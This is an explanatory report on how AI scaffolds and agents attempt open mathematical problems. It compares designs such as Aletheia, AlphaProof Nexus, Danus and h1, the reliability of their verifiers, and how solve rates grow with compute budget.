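Grading like this would be very hard to extend to the largest collections of AI proofs. At the same rate, refereeing solutions to the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release would take well over 500 working days, and longer papers would take more. Finding willing referees could be harder than paying them, since only a few people may know a subfield well enough. Feng and colleagues had non-specialists do the first round of marking for the Erdős answers, and accepted that this might make the judgements less accurate. They found that the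 slowest part was working out whether a correct solution was new and answered the right question.

Most of this work has to be repeated for each new system. A computer can easily rerun Comparator on a new model's submissions, but a new prose proof needs a new round of human review, even if the problem is old. First Proof also can't reuse its problems, because it publishes the solutions after each batch. It ran three batches in 2026 and plans a fourth for January 2027, each with new problems, new human proofs to check and another meeting of referees.

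Having AI grade the proofs could save time. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* describes a scaffold called Ansatz, which its developers tried on the third batch with a second language model as the grader. The grader compared the results with the published answers, which the developers say was not a review of the proofs. This comparison can catch an answer of "true" where the right answer is "false", but it could easily miss a bad proof of a true statement.

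*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes an AI checker that examines the individual steps of a proof. Its developers tested it on Aletheia's faulty Euler characteristic argument. They first removed a second proof that depended on the faulty one and stated an assumption that specialists in the area take for granted. They thought that without these changes the checker would probably have flagged the missing assumption or a later error and missed the real mistake. They could make these changes only because mathematicians had already found the mistake, which would not be the case for a new proof.

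## How do scaffolds spend extra compute on a problem?

Many scaffolds use a language model to check draft proofs during the search, and they discard drafts, repair them or pass them on to people based on the results. Checking proofs and recording the results of earlier attempts both use compute that could have gone into new attempts. The main designs differ in how they divide compute among these tasks and in what kind of feedback they get on whether an attempt is working.

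### One model with a shell, an editor and Lean

The simplest common design spends its whole budget on one long attempt. Adamczewski's base agent for the integer-sequence conjectures has only a command line, a text editor and a tool that shows the remaining budget. The model keeps using these tools until it resolves the conjecture or reaches a limit.

The most useful feedback comes from Lean. For the toy conjecture about differences, the model might write a proof for k = 5 that assumes the set contains 2 and omits the mirror-image case, where the set contains 10. Lean would report the missing case, and the model could add it.

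The scaffold leaves the mathematical strategy to the model, which decides whether to test small cases, write a search program or break the theorem into lemmas (smaller results that help to prove it). This suits problems that a single line of reasoning can solve, but the model may settle on a bad idea early and spend the rest of the budget on it.

### Independent attempts

A scaffold can reduce that danger by running several attempts separately and keeping any that succeeds. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, at least one of 20 will succeed about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). Nearly all the compute goes into new attempts, and nothing learned in one attempt is used in the others.

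The basic version of Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, described by Tsoukalas and colleagues, runs copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro in parallel. Each copy starts with a Lean file that has the word "sorry" where the proof should be, a placeholder that lets the file compile with gaps in its proof. The model edits the file, and Lean returns any errors after each edit. If a session ends with gaps remaining, the model adds a comment with lessons from the attempt, and a new session starts from the same file. All the copies stop as soon as one has a complete proof.

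The 64% figure assumes that the model has the same chance on every problem, which is far from true in practice. Kung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, had Gemini 3.1 Pro write 128 Lean proofs for each of 30 competition-style problems. On average, 4.6% of the proofs were valid. If the problems had all been equally hard, the model would almost certainly have solved every one in 128 attempts, but it solved only six. Independent attempts therefore help with problems that the model can solve with some luck, but add little when its chance is close to zero.

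### Why selection depends on the checker

Running 20 attempts is only useful if something can pick out the successful one. Lean does this for formal proofs. For proofs in ordinary prose, scaffolds usually rely on another language model, which makes mistakes.

Suppose a system writes 2,000 candidate proofs and 5% of them are right. Its checker accepts 95% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones.

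| | Written | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 100 | 95 |
| Wrong | 1,900 | 190 |
| Total | 2,000 | 285 |

Only a third of the accepted proofs (95 of 285) are right. The checker accepts nearly all of the right candidates and only a tenth of the wrong ones, but there are so many wrong candidates that 190 of them are accepted.

Writing more candidates doesn't help, because only a third of the accepted proofs would still be right. If only 0.5% of the candidates were right, as on a harder problem, less than 5% of the proofs the same checker accepts would be right. A checker that works well on textbook exercises may therefore be nearly useless on open problems.

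A second check would help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. About 90 right proofs and 19 wrong ones would pass both checks, so 83% of the accepted proofs would be right. But two copies of the same model probably make many of the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

Retrying until the checker accepts something is riskier still. If the system can't solve the problem, all its candidates are wrong, and the checker has a 10% chance of accepting each one. The chance that it has accepted a wrong proof reaches 65% after ten tries and keeps rising as the system spends more compute on further tries.

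Apart from rare bugs in the kernel itself, a Lean kernel accepts only valid proofs of the stated theorem. If the model could write only 20 of the 100 correct arguments in Lean, the kernel would accept those 20 and the system would lose the other 80. But the system could make any number of attempts without accepting a false proof.

### Aletheia: write, criticise, revise

Google DeepMind's Aletheia uses criticism to improve its drafts as well as to choose between them. *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) describes three components, a generator, a verifier and a reviser. The generator writes a candidate solution, and the verifier checks it. If the verifier finds no fault, the solution becomes the final output. If the solution needs minor fixes, the reviser makes them and the verifier checks the new version. If the solution has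 a critical flaw, the generator starts again.

On the toy conjecture, a draft that leaves out the mirror-image case would probably go to the reviser. A draft with a supposed proof of the conjecture for every k should go back to the generator if the verifier detects that k = 5 fails.

Aletheia spends its compute on long reasoning by all three of its components and on web searches to check citations. The whole loop runs in natural language, according to *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026). Aletheia can therefore work on problems whose background is missing from Mathlib, and its feedback can explain what is wrong with an idea. But the verifier is fallible. Because every component runs on Gemini Deep Think, the verifier may well miss the kinds of error that the generator tends to make.

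Aletheia can also report that it has failed to solve a problem, which Luong and Mirrokni say made researchers more efficient. The calculation about repeated tries suggests that this is because a system that never gives up will eventually get a wrong proof past its own checker. In the December run on Bloom's list, 31.5% of the gradable answers that had passed Aletheia's verifier were technically correct.

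*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Rethlas, an open-source agent that has a similar loop with more detailed instructions. Its generator has a set of named skills, such as building toy examples, looking for counterexamples and splitting a goal into parts. When every plan fails, the generator looks for what the failures have in common. It can also search about 13.6 million mathematical statements from papers.

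The Rethlas verifier is instructed to confirm that each cited theorem exists and that its terms mean the same thing in the proof as in the source. Checking that the theorem exists should catch an invented citation like the one to Guth's paper in the second batch of First Proof. If the proof never uses one of the problem's assumptions, the verifier must also work out whether the assumption is unnecessary or a step is missing.

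### AlphaProof Nexus: evolving unfinished proofs

The full version of AlphaProof Nexus lets its attempts build on each other. It keeps a database of sketches, which are Lean files that compile but may still have gaps. Several copies of the model work at once, and each repeats these steps:

1. Take one promising sketch from the database as the parent, and two others for ideas.
2. Give them to Gemini 3.1 Pro, along with notes on the gaps that earlier attempts could not fill. Sometimes add an instruction, such as to combine earlier ideas or try something completely new.
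3. Let the model make up to 90 edits, with Lean checking each one. The model can also ask AlphaProof, a specialised Lean prover, to fill gaps, but no more than five times.
4. Check that the model has not changed the theorem. Look up each remaining gap in a shared record of subgoals that AlphaProof has already proved or disproved, and send it the new ones.
5. Stop if the proof is complete and passes a final check. Otherwise, add the new sketch to the database and go back to the first step.

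An evolutionary search has to rank unfinished proof sketches, and Lean can't do this because it treats a proof with one easy gap and a proof with nothing but gaps as equally incomplete. Tsoukalas and colleagues therefore use a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, to compare up to seven sketches at a time. It ranks them by how clear the strategy is, how plausible the remaining gaps are and how new the approach is.

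The system turns these rankings into Elo scores, the kind of rating used for chess players:

Elo = 1200 + 400 log₁₀ λ,

where λ is the sketch's estimated strength. A sketch that is ten times as strong as another has a score 400 points higher, and the model should rank it above the other in about 10 of 11 comparisons.

Always choosing the sketch with the highest Elo score would put all the effort into one idea. The system instead takes the top 64 sketches and chooses the parent with the highest value of

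q + 0.2 × √V ÷ (v + 1).

Here q is the sketch's Elo score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, v is the number of times the system has chosen that sketch, and V is the total number of choices across all 64 sketches. Suppose V is 100. The top sketch has q = 1 and the system has chosen it 19 times, so its value is 1.10. A middling sketch with q = 0.5 that the system has chosen twice has a value of 1.17, so the system chooses it next. If the ratings stay the same, the middling sketch's value then falls to about 1.00, below the top sketch's.

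Problem 125 on Bloom's site shows how the parts work together. It concerns sums of two numbers, one with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and the other with only those digits in base 4. The question is whether, for all large N, these sums make up at least a fixed positive share of the numbers up to N. In one sketch, AlphaProof proved three of the four subgoals but not the one with the main difficulty. Gemini then split that subgoal into three lemmas: some powers of 3 are close to powers of 4, the sums leave gaps there, and those gaps settle the question. AlphaProof proved all three, and the answer is no.

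This design suits problems that break into pieces small enough for AlphaProof, but does badly when nobody can find such a breakdown. Tsoukalas and colleagues looked at the best-rated sketches for problems the agent failed to solve. Often the sketch moved the whole difficulty into a single lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, even when the model was told not to do this. Other sketches relied on supposedly known results that did not exist.

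Rating such sketches too highly wastes compute, but it can't lead to a false proof being accepted, because Lean still checks the final proof. This is a much safer use of a fallible model than Aletheia's, where the model's judgment determines what counts as finished.

*ProofEvolve* (2026) describes a search that raises an unfinished proof's grade each time Lean certifies another subgoal. This is more objective than having a model grade the proof, but the grade could still mislead if the certified subgoals are all easy and the remaining one restates the original problem.

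### Danus and Ansatz: sharing established claims

A long proof can be hard to complete in a single conversation even when each step is manageable. Danus (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among three to nine copies of the Rethlas generator, called workers. The workers share a "fact graph", which stores claims that a verifier has accepted and links each claim to the ones used in its proof.

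A main agent gives the workers different directions, including attempts to refute the statement. Each worker usually works on one small claim and submits it with a proof. A fresh copy of the verifier reads the submission and can look up the earlier facts it relies on. If the verifier finds a fault, the worker revises the proof and resubmits it. Otherwise, the claim enters the graph as a fact. The search ends when the original statement or its refutation becomes a fact.

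For the toy conjecture at k = 5, one worker could establish that each difference from 1 to 10 must occur exactly once. Another could use this fact to show that the set must contain 1, 2, 9 and 11, or their mirror image. A third could then show that no fifth number fits. No worker would need to read the others' proofs, which helps because language models reason more reliably with less irrelevant text in their context.

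Every hour or two, the main agent reads the workers' logs, gets strategic advice from GPT-5.5 Pro and reassigns the workers. It cannot add facts itself, so its favorable assessment of a strategy can't become an established claim.

Much of the compute goes into facts that the final proof never uses. One of the easier problems was about the sequence 1, 2, 10, ..., in which each term is a weighted sum of products of earlier ones. The conjecture was that the nth term grows like a constant times n! × n⁴. Danus proved it in about 90 minutes with five workers, and the proof used 37 of the 100 facts they established. A harder problem, about extending a geometric construction to abstract structures called matroids, took seven workers about five days. That proof used 664 (21%) of the 3,157 facts they established. Some unused facts came from abandoned approaches, which nobody could have known in advance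 would fail.

A proof built from hundreds of facts needs a very reliable verifier. If each accepted fact independently had a one in a thousand chance of being false, a proof that used 664 of them would have a nearly 50% chance of including a false one. Liu and colleagues report that their verifier made essentially no such mistakes, and experts confirmed the finished proofs. This is encouraging evidence that the facts used in the papers are correct, but errors among the unused facts could have gone unnoticed.

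Danus can also withdraw a fact, along with everything that depends on it. On a problem about singularities, an expert noticed that a cited paper had defined "nilpotent" incorrectly. Danus withdrew 23 facts, found a correct source and rebuilt the proof.

When the search ends, Danus writes a paper and sends the whole draft back to the verifier, because joining correct facts into prose can introduce new errors. In one case, the draft misstated a key lemma that was correct in the fact graph. The verifier rejected the draft, and Danus fixed it.

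Ansatz, the scaffold from *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, keeps a second graph for material that is not established, such as plans, obstacles and failed attempts. An agent called the curator marks each plan as open, active, blocked, dead or closed, and can score its promise from 0 to 1. Workers use the resulting ranking to choose what to do next. The curator's role is similar to that of the raters in AlphaProof Nexus, since its scores direct effort but cannot establish a claim. Ansatz can also retrieve results from earlier projects, but a worker must prove them again before using them.

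Danus and Ansatz accept claims after review by a language model rather than formal checking, as Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Turing Agent*. Kung and colleagues' LEAP keeps a similar graph in Lean. Before LEAP works on a set of proposed lemmas, Lean must confirm that together they would imply the theorem. A lemma that merely restates the theorem would pass this check, so a language model also judges whether the lemmas make the problem easier. Nothing false can enter LEAP's store of proved lemmas, but each lemma has to be stated and proved in Lean. Danus and Ansatz suit long proofs in fields where that would be too slow or difficult.

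### OpenAI's ten thousand agents

The largest run with published details is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. The problem was whether a smoothly moving three-dimensional fluid can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) outlines how the search worked.

After hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems, OpenAI began running agents on all the open Millennium problems and a few others on 1 September 2026. The agents used an unreleased model and worked in groups. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that solutions always stay smooth, while others tried to prove that they can break down.

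Nearly 100 agents then worked for about 50 hours on an easier problem, the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. They found that the motion of such a fluid can break down. After this result, OpenAI considered Navier–Stokes the most promising target, so it moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. It also switched to a further trained version of the model when one became available.

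OpenAI encouraged the groups to try different approaches. It later used its coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to others. The group that found the solution had received ideas this way. It had about 10,000 agents working at once and produced the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

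The Navier–Stokes work produced about 130 billion tokens and 2.7 million messages. That is an average of roughly 13 million tokens and 270 messages for each of the 10,000 agents, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. Unless the messages were very long, most of the compute went into the agents' own work rather than communication.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes a run in which an Anthropic model coordinated about 60 subagents and wrote 31 million tokens, about 1/4,000 as many as OpenAI's run used. It improved a bound related to the Riemann hypothesis, raising the proportion of certain points known to lie on a particular line from about 42% to more than 66%.

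During the search, the agents got feedback from code, other members of their group and the ideas that OpenAI passed between groups. OpenAI does not explain how the agents decided which of each other's claims to trust. The Lean check showed whether the final proof was correct, but it came too late to guide the search. People also made some of the most important decisions, including to concentrate on one problem.

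This approach suits problems with many plausible routes to an answer that is important enough to justify the expense. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, which implies about $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes alone. OpenAI's actual costs may have been quite different, since it used an unreleased model on its own computers.

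## Do elaborate scaffolds solve more than a simple agent or a single prompt?

Teams that announce a new scaffold have often also switched to a newer model or spent more per problem, so it is hard to tell how much the scaffold contributed. The claim that scaffolds help can also mean that an agent beats a single prompt, that an elaborate agent beats a simple one, or that a large budget beats a small one. Agents clearly beat single prompts at writing Lean proofs, and larger budgets usually help. It is much less clear whether an elaborate agent beats a simple one at the same cost.

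### A single prompt against an agent

Kung and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on the twelve problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, an undergraduate contest where the median score was 2 out of 120. The model was given each problem's statement in Lean and attempted 128 proofs of it without feedback. All 1,536 attempts failed. The same model proved all twelve problems when it ran inside their scaffold, LEAP.

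A scaffold much simpler than LEAP was enough for these problems. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop developed at Meta in which the model edits a Lean file and sees Lean's errors after every edit. The model can also search Mathlib and test fragments of a proof. If the checker rejects a submitted proof, a language model summarises the attempt, and the prover continues from the same file with only that summary in its context. The loop does not prescribe how to split up the problem. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, h1 solved all twelve Putnam problems in one run each, for about $7 per problem.

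The single prompts failed mainly because writing a long Lean proof without compiling it is so hard. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, with 128 tries at each of 60 olympiad-style problems, proved seven, while LEAP proved 42. Gemini still proved only seven when Kung and colleagues also gave it a correct prose proof to translate.

Single prompts do much better when the answer can be in prose. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro gave passing answers to five of the ten problems in First Proof's second batch with one prompt each, and OpenAI used a single prompt for most of the problems it attempted for its October release.

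### 492 conjectures about integer sequences

Adamczewski's OEIS Open tests simple agents on many open conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public database whose contributors often add conjectures to the entries. One conjecture concerns numbers that use at most two different digits in every base from 3 upwards. For example, 43 is 1121 in base 3, 223 in base 4, 133 in base 5 and 111 in base 6, and it has at most two digits in higher bases. Felix Fröhlich conjectured in 2019 that 43 is the largest such number, and a model proved it for $5.

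Other problems took more work. In 2013 Zhi-Wei Sun conjectured a limit on how far the sequence 2ᵏ − k must run to produce every possible remainder on division by n. A model disproved this for $56 by showing that the limit fails at n = 550,172. The most expensive resolution, a proof about remainders of a ratio of factorials, cost $130.

Tsoukalas and colleagues, the AlphaProof Nexus team at Google DeepMind, had assembled the list for their own experiment. They started with 2,649 open conjectures and used Gemini to pick 500 that were interesting but not famous and that looked suitable for automated proving. A Gemini-based agent then wrote these in Lean, and the team later dropped eight because of a Lean upgrade. Because Gemini selected for suitability, the solve rate on the remaining 492 is probably higher than it would be on all 2,649.

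Few of the conjectures seem to have had much attention. For 47% of them, the encyclopedia's entry for the sequence lists no links or references. Adamczewski points out that this is indirect evidence, since people can study a sequence without looking at a particular conjecture about it. The list has 127 proposers, but Sun alone proposed 37% of the conjectures.

Integer sequences are fairly easy to define in Lean, which should limit misformalizations, but some still occurred. In one entry, Neil Sloane, the encyclopedia's founder, had conjectured that a sequence matches one in a figure from someone else's paper, apart from a shift. The Lean version defined the figure's sequence as a copy of the first, so the statement was trivially true, and a model proved it for $3.

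Using Adamczewski's minimal base agent, each model made one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $50 and 72 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30%, GPT-5.5 resolved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash resolved 22%. These results are based on checks with SafeVerify, an older checker similar to Comparator. When Adamczewski rechecked Opus 4.8's submissions with Comparator, its total of resolved conjectures fell from 147 to 144, mostly because five of the Lean statements had an unusual defect.

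On the random subset of 100, with $200 per attempt, scores ranged from 29% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 44% for Claude Fable 5. The top score's rise from 30% to 44% therefore reflects both a newer model and a larger budget.

Adamczewski also tried two additions to the base agent on this subset, and neither improved accuracy. One was the offline library of mathematics papers that Epoch AI later used for the Erdős conjectures. The other gave the model longer instructions and let it delegate work to subagents, keep persistent notes and maintain a to-do list.

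One strength of this test is that the models, problems and budget stayed the same while the agent changed. But with 100 problems, the standard error on a score of 40% is about five percentage points, so the test could easily miss a gain of a few points. The library may also have contained little that was useful for such obscure conjectures. The agent with subagents is also still far simpler than the full version of AlphaProof Nexus.

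### Why 147 against 44 is not a test of scaffolds

AlphaProof Nexus resolved 44 of the same 492 conjectures (9%), less than a third as many as Claude Opus 4.8 in the simple agent. The costs look similar. Adamczewski's three models cost an average of $6 to $10 for each conjecture they resolved, and the Nexus developers told him theirs cost roughly $10.

Adamczewski suggests that this fits the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that general methods using more computation eventually beat methods based on human knowledge of a problem. On this view, it is better to give a model basic tools and let it decide how to work.

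That may be right, but the comparison can't establish it because the models also differed. The provers in Nexus used Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026. GPT-5.5 came out about two months later and Claude Opus 4.8 about three months later. The simple agent could have won because it was simple, because it had a better model, or both.

It is hard to say how much difference a few months of model progress would make. Moalla and colleagues ran several models in h1 on 100 conjectures that mathematicians had already solved. Gemini 3.1 Pro needed a budget of $25 per problem to prove 66 of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, needed less than $9. But the two newest models in Adamczewski's test scored only a few points higher than the previous generation. If progress between generations is usually that slow on these conjectures, a newer model would explain only a small part of the gap between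 9% and 30%.

The 44 results were also checked more thoroughly than the 147. Before attempting a conjecture, Nexus had to prove that the Lean definition gave the right first few terms of the sequence, and people then reviewed all 44 results. Nobody reviewed the 147 in the same way, so they may include more cases like Sloane's. Easy misformalizations probably explain some of the difference between the two counts, but explaining all of it would take about a hundred of them.

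Average cost per success also leaves out the money spent on failures. If Opus 4.8 spent the full $50 on each of the 345 conjectures it failed to resolve, its cost per resolved conjecture, including failures, was about $127. Two systems can therefore have the same average cost per success even if one spends far more overall.

A controlled comparison would run both scaffolds with the same version of the same model, on a list of problems fixed in advance. Both would get the same total budget, counting failed attempts and any helper models, and the same verifier and human review. Each would also need enough repeat runs to average out luck. For the sequence conjectures, this could mean running Adamczewski's agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro, or Nexus with Claude Opus 4.8.

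### The same model in simple and elaborate agents

Tsoukalas and colleagues, who developed Nexus, made a similar comparison on a much smaller set of problems. Their full agent had resolved nine of 353 Erdős statements, unambiguously settling four problems, with a limit of 3,000 sessions per statement. They then gave the same nine statements to the basic version, whose provers work separately.

The basic agent resolved all nine. This surprised the developers, who had chosen the full agent because simple loops were doing poorly on competition problems when they planned the project. On problems 125 and 138, the full agent was much faster and cost a half to a fifth as much as the basic agent. On most of the others, it cost about twice as much.

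The comparison favored the full agent because it included only the nine statements that agent had already solved. The basic agent could match that number but not exceed it, and nobody knows how many of the other 344 statements it would have resolved. Some of the full agent's successes also depended on luck. When it retried six of the nine statements ten times each, it succeeded in 43 of 60 attempts. It might therefore have solved a few of the 344 statements it failed on if it had tried them again.

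Changing the model had a much larger effect. Tsoukalas and colleagues replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro in the basic agent with two smaller models, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Neither solved any of the nine statements in 100 attempts at each. AlphaProof, the specialised prover in the full agent, also solved none of them on its own. The gap between a large and a small model may be much greater than the gap produced by a few months of progress, but these results show that a change of model could easily outweigh a change of scaffold.

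Moalla and colleagues later ran h1 on the six statements for which the Nexus team had published the most detailed comparison. All the agents used Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows the average chance of at least one success in a given number of attempts.

| Agent | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nexus, basic | 36% | 63% | 82% |
| h1 | 69% | 80% | 83% |
| Nexus, full | 72% | not reported | not reported |

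Someone who looked only at single attempts would conclude that the full Nexus agent is twice as good as the basic one. But one attempt by the full agent uses ten provers at once, while one attempt by the basic agent uses a single prover. Ten basic attempts together have a success rate of 82%, higher than the full agent's 72%. Much of the apparent benefit of the scaffold comes from the larger budget. (More compute also helps on the sequence conjectures, where ten times the spending adds roughly ten percentage points.)

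Attempts by h1 and Nexus also differ in length, so cost is a better basis for comparing them. Leaving out problem 125, h1 succeeded in 66 of 80 attempts, at an average cost of $121 per success. The full Nexus agent succeeded in 38 of 50, at $317 per success. Groups of three basic attempts succeeded 75% of the time, at $191 per success. These averages again omit the cost of failures, which the Nexus team did not publish. When Moalla and colleagues included h1's failures, its average cost was $138 per attempt.

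On those five statements, a simple agent did at least as well as the elaborate one and cost less. This is the closest thing to a clean test on recently open problems, but it is small, and h1's developers had an obvious interest in the result. They also had to reconstruct the starting files from those the Nexus team had released.

Moalla and colleagues also ran h1, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, on 236 targets listed as open in Formal Conjectures. It settled eight (3%), two of them after the researchers had corrected the Lean statement. One of the eight concerns W(k), the smallest N for which every colouring of the numbers from 1 to N with two colours includes k evenly spaced numbers of the same colour, and h1 proved that W(k) grows faster than 2ᵏ.

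### Where elaborate scaffolds still help

Problem 125, about sums of numbers with restricted digits in bases 3 and 4, is the strongest evidence in favor of an elaborate scaffold. The full Nexus agent solved it in five of ten attempts, after splitting the hardest step into three lemmas. The basic attempts were run in ten groups of ten, and only one group produced a solution. All 16 of h1's attempts failed.

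All 16 of those attempts ended because Lean took too long to respond and the harness could not recover, so Moalla and colleagues blame h1's connection to Lean. This explains h1's failures better than the basic agent's. LEAP, which also breaks theorems into lemmas, solved 125 and the other eight statements using the same model, so splitting up the proof probably helped on 125.

Moalla and colleagues found a similar case among theorems with known proofs. They compared h1 with MerLean, an entrant in First Proof's third batch, on 23 theorems at the level of a PhD qualifying exam, with both using Claude Opus 4.7. MerLean proved ten theorems at $118 per success, and h1 proved nine at $44 per success. The theorem that only MerLean proved came from group theory. MerLean proved it in just over three hours by dividing it into 32 parts, while h1 failed in eleven attempts that together took 255 hours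 and cost $6,000.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 proved that theorem too, which suggests that some scaffolds compensate for weaknesses that later models no longer have. This does not show that h1 matches MerLean, since MerLean might also have improved with a newer model. A research team that needs an answer now may still find such a scaffold worth paying for.

Prose proofs offer another test, because the model has no compiler to check its steps. In First Proof's second batch, ProofCouncil and the UCLA system used the same main model as plain ChatGPT. ProofCouncil solved one more problem than ChatGPT at 27 times the cost, and the UCLA system matched ChatGPT's score at 41 times the cost. With ten problems and one run each, a one-problem lead could be luck, although ProofCouncil was two problems ahead of the best plain model in October.

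It would be useful to know how ChatGPT would have done with ProofCouncil's budget, which would have covered about 27 proofs of each problem. ChatGPT would then have needed a reliable way to choose between them, and a prose scaffold may justify its cost by providing one.

The largest reported advantage over general-purpose agents is in translating mathematics into Lean. Chen and colleagues compared their scaffold, Turing Agent, with the coding agents Codex CLI and Claude Code, running each with the same two models. On 143 problems from theoretical computer science, Turing Agent produced faithful Lean statements for 57% to 62%, substantially more than the best other system. Turing Agent was given the mathematics to translate, so the result is not evidence that it is better at solving open problems.

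Turing Agent has a separate review step to catch misformalizations, in which an agent compares the original text with the Lean version and its definitions. The coding agents get plenty of feedback from the compiler, but none on whether the Lean version matches the original meaning unless they check this themselves. Extra structure may therefore be most useful when it adds a check that the model's tools do not provide.

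### Not all simple agents are alike

Two simple agents with the same model can differ much more in how many problems they solve than h1 and the full Nexus agent do. AxProverBase and h1 both repeatedly ask a model for a Lean proof and report the errors, but AxProverBase has the model rewrite the whole proof after each round, whereas h1 lets it edit a few lines. When Moalla and colleagues ran both with Gemini 3 Flash on 100 Putnam problems, with $20 for each, AxProverBase solved 18 and h1 solved 69.

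Many of AxProverBase's failures had little to do with mathematics. In 42% of the proofs that failed to compile, Lean stopped at a line that tried to load a nonexistent library file. On a problem from 1972, the agent used up its $20 on 287 attempts to compile a proof, and 175 of them failed this way. In h1, the file already loads all of Mathlib, so the model can't make this mistake, and it solved the same problem for 15 cents.

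Some agents also stop too early or get stuck. On 100 advanced algebra problems, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 63 in Claude Code with its usual tools and 73 when Moalla and colleagues added their Lean tools and instructions. In h1, which starts another round whenever the checker rejects a proof, the model solved 83. On one problem, Claude Code submitted the same file 170 times.

The wording of the prompt can also affect results. The detailed instructions in h1 tell the model not to give up because a problem is open, and tell the summarising model not to pass on any suggestion that the problem is too hard. On the six Erdős statements, one attempt with these instructions did better than six attempts with a one-line prompt, with the same $150 limit per attempt.

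These differences make it easy to overrate an elaborate scaffold by testing it against a weak simple agent. Goedel-Architect plans a proof as a network of lemmas and assigns separate agents to prove them. Its paper compares it with a simple tool-using agent running DeepSeek V4 Flash, which solved 54.5% of a sample of 200 Putnam problems in 32 tries at each. Goedel-Architect's best result with DeepSeek models was 597 of the full set of 672 (89%), using four runs and prose proofs as a starting point. The gap of more than 30 percentage points overstates the scaffold's benefit, because h1 solved 598 of the 672 with DeepSeek V4 Flash in a single run, at an estimated $1.08 per problem against Goedel-Architect's $1.47.

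## How does the solve rate grow with budget and repeated attempts?

Goedel-Architect's best Putnam score took four runs and h1's took one, so a fair comparison depends partly on how much three more runs raise a score. The size of that increase depends on the problems as much as on the system.

### Retrying one problem and retrying a list

Suppose a system has probability p of solving a certain problem each time it tries, and no attempt affects another. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

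pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p is 10%, ten attempts give a 65% chance of success and 22 attempts give 90%.

A benchmark score is an average over many problems, and p differs from one problem to the next. For N problems with probabilities p₁, p₂, ..., p_N, the expected solve rate after k attempts at each is

(1/N) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k].

Two invented lists of 100 problems show how much differences in p between problems matter. On the even list, every problem has p = 10%, while on the uneven list, ten problems have p = 91% and the other 90 have p = 1%. The average p is 10% on both lists, so one attempt at each problem should solve about ten problems on either.

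| Attempts at each problem | Even list | Uneven list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 19% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 67% |

On the uneven list, the first attempts solve nearly all the easy problems, and each later attempt has only a 1% chance of solving a given hard problem. Retrying helps most on the even list, because for a given average p, any spread in difficulty lowers pass@k. Putting the average into the formula for a single problem therefore overestimates how much retries help.

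The problems on real lists seem to vary widely in difficulty. Claude Opus 4.8 and two other models resolved 30%, 26% and 22% of the 492 integer-sequence conjectures. If each model had the same chance on every conjecture and the models succeeded independently, the three together should have resolved about 293 conjectures (60%). But *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, Adamczewski's post to an online discussion group, gives a total of 160 across all his experiments. That is only 13 more than Opus 4.8 resolved alone, even though the total includes ten further runs with four times the budget on the subset of 100. The other models mostly resolved conjectures that Opus 4.8 also resolved.

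### Spending more on each attempt

The alternative to retrying is to let each attempt run longer. To measure the effect, Adamczewski recorded the cost at which the model resolved each conjecture. A single run with a $200 cap then gives an estimate for every lower cap. For example, the estimated solve rate at $20 is the share of conjectures the model resolved for $20 or less.

Solve rates rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending, with no clear plateau at $200. On this trend, doubling the budget adds about three points.

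We would expect a straight line like this if the costs of resolving the conjectures were spread evenly over orders of magnitude, with as many costing $2 to $20 as $20 to $200. On the even list above, going from one attempt to ten adds 55 points. The rise here is much shallower, at ten points per tenfold increase, which is another sign that the conjectures differ greatly in difficulty.

The cost grows exponentially with the solve rate, because each additional ten percentage points requires ten times the budget. If the trend continued from 44% at $200, the solve rate would be 54% at $2,000 and 64% at $20,000. On the subset of 100, raising the cap from $200 to $2,000 would add ten resolutions and leave 46 conjectures unresolved. The model would spend another $1,800 on each of those 46, or about $83,000 in total, so each new resolution would cost more than $8,000. The trend also has to flatten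 somewhere below 100%, but nobody knows where.

Adamczewski projects that the best current models would resolve about 216 of the 492 conjectures at $200 each, up from 147 at $50. Part of this increase comes from a change of model rather than the larger budget. Claude Opus 4.8 produced the 147, while 216 is 44% of 492, which was the score of a newer model, Claude Fable 5, on the random subset. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored between 36% and 41% on that subset with the same $200, depending on the agent, so the newer model added roughly three to eight percentage points.

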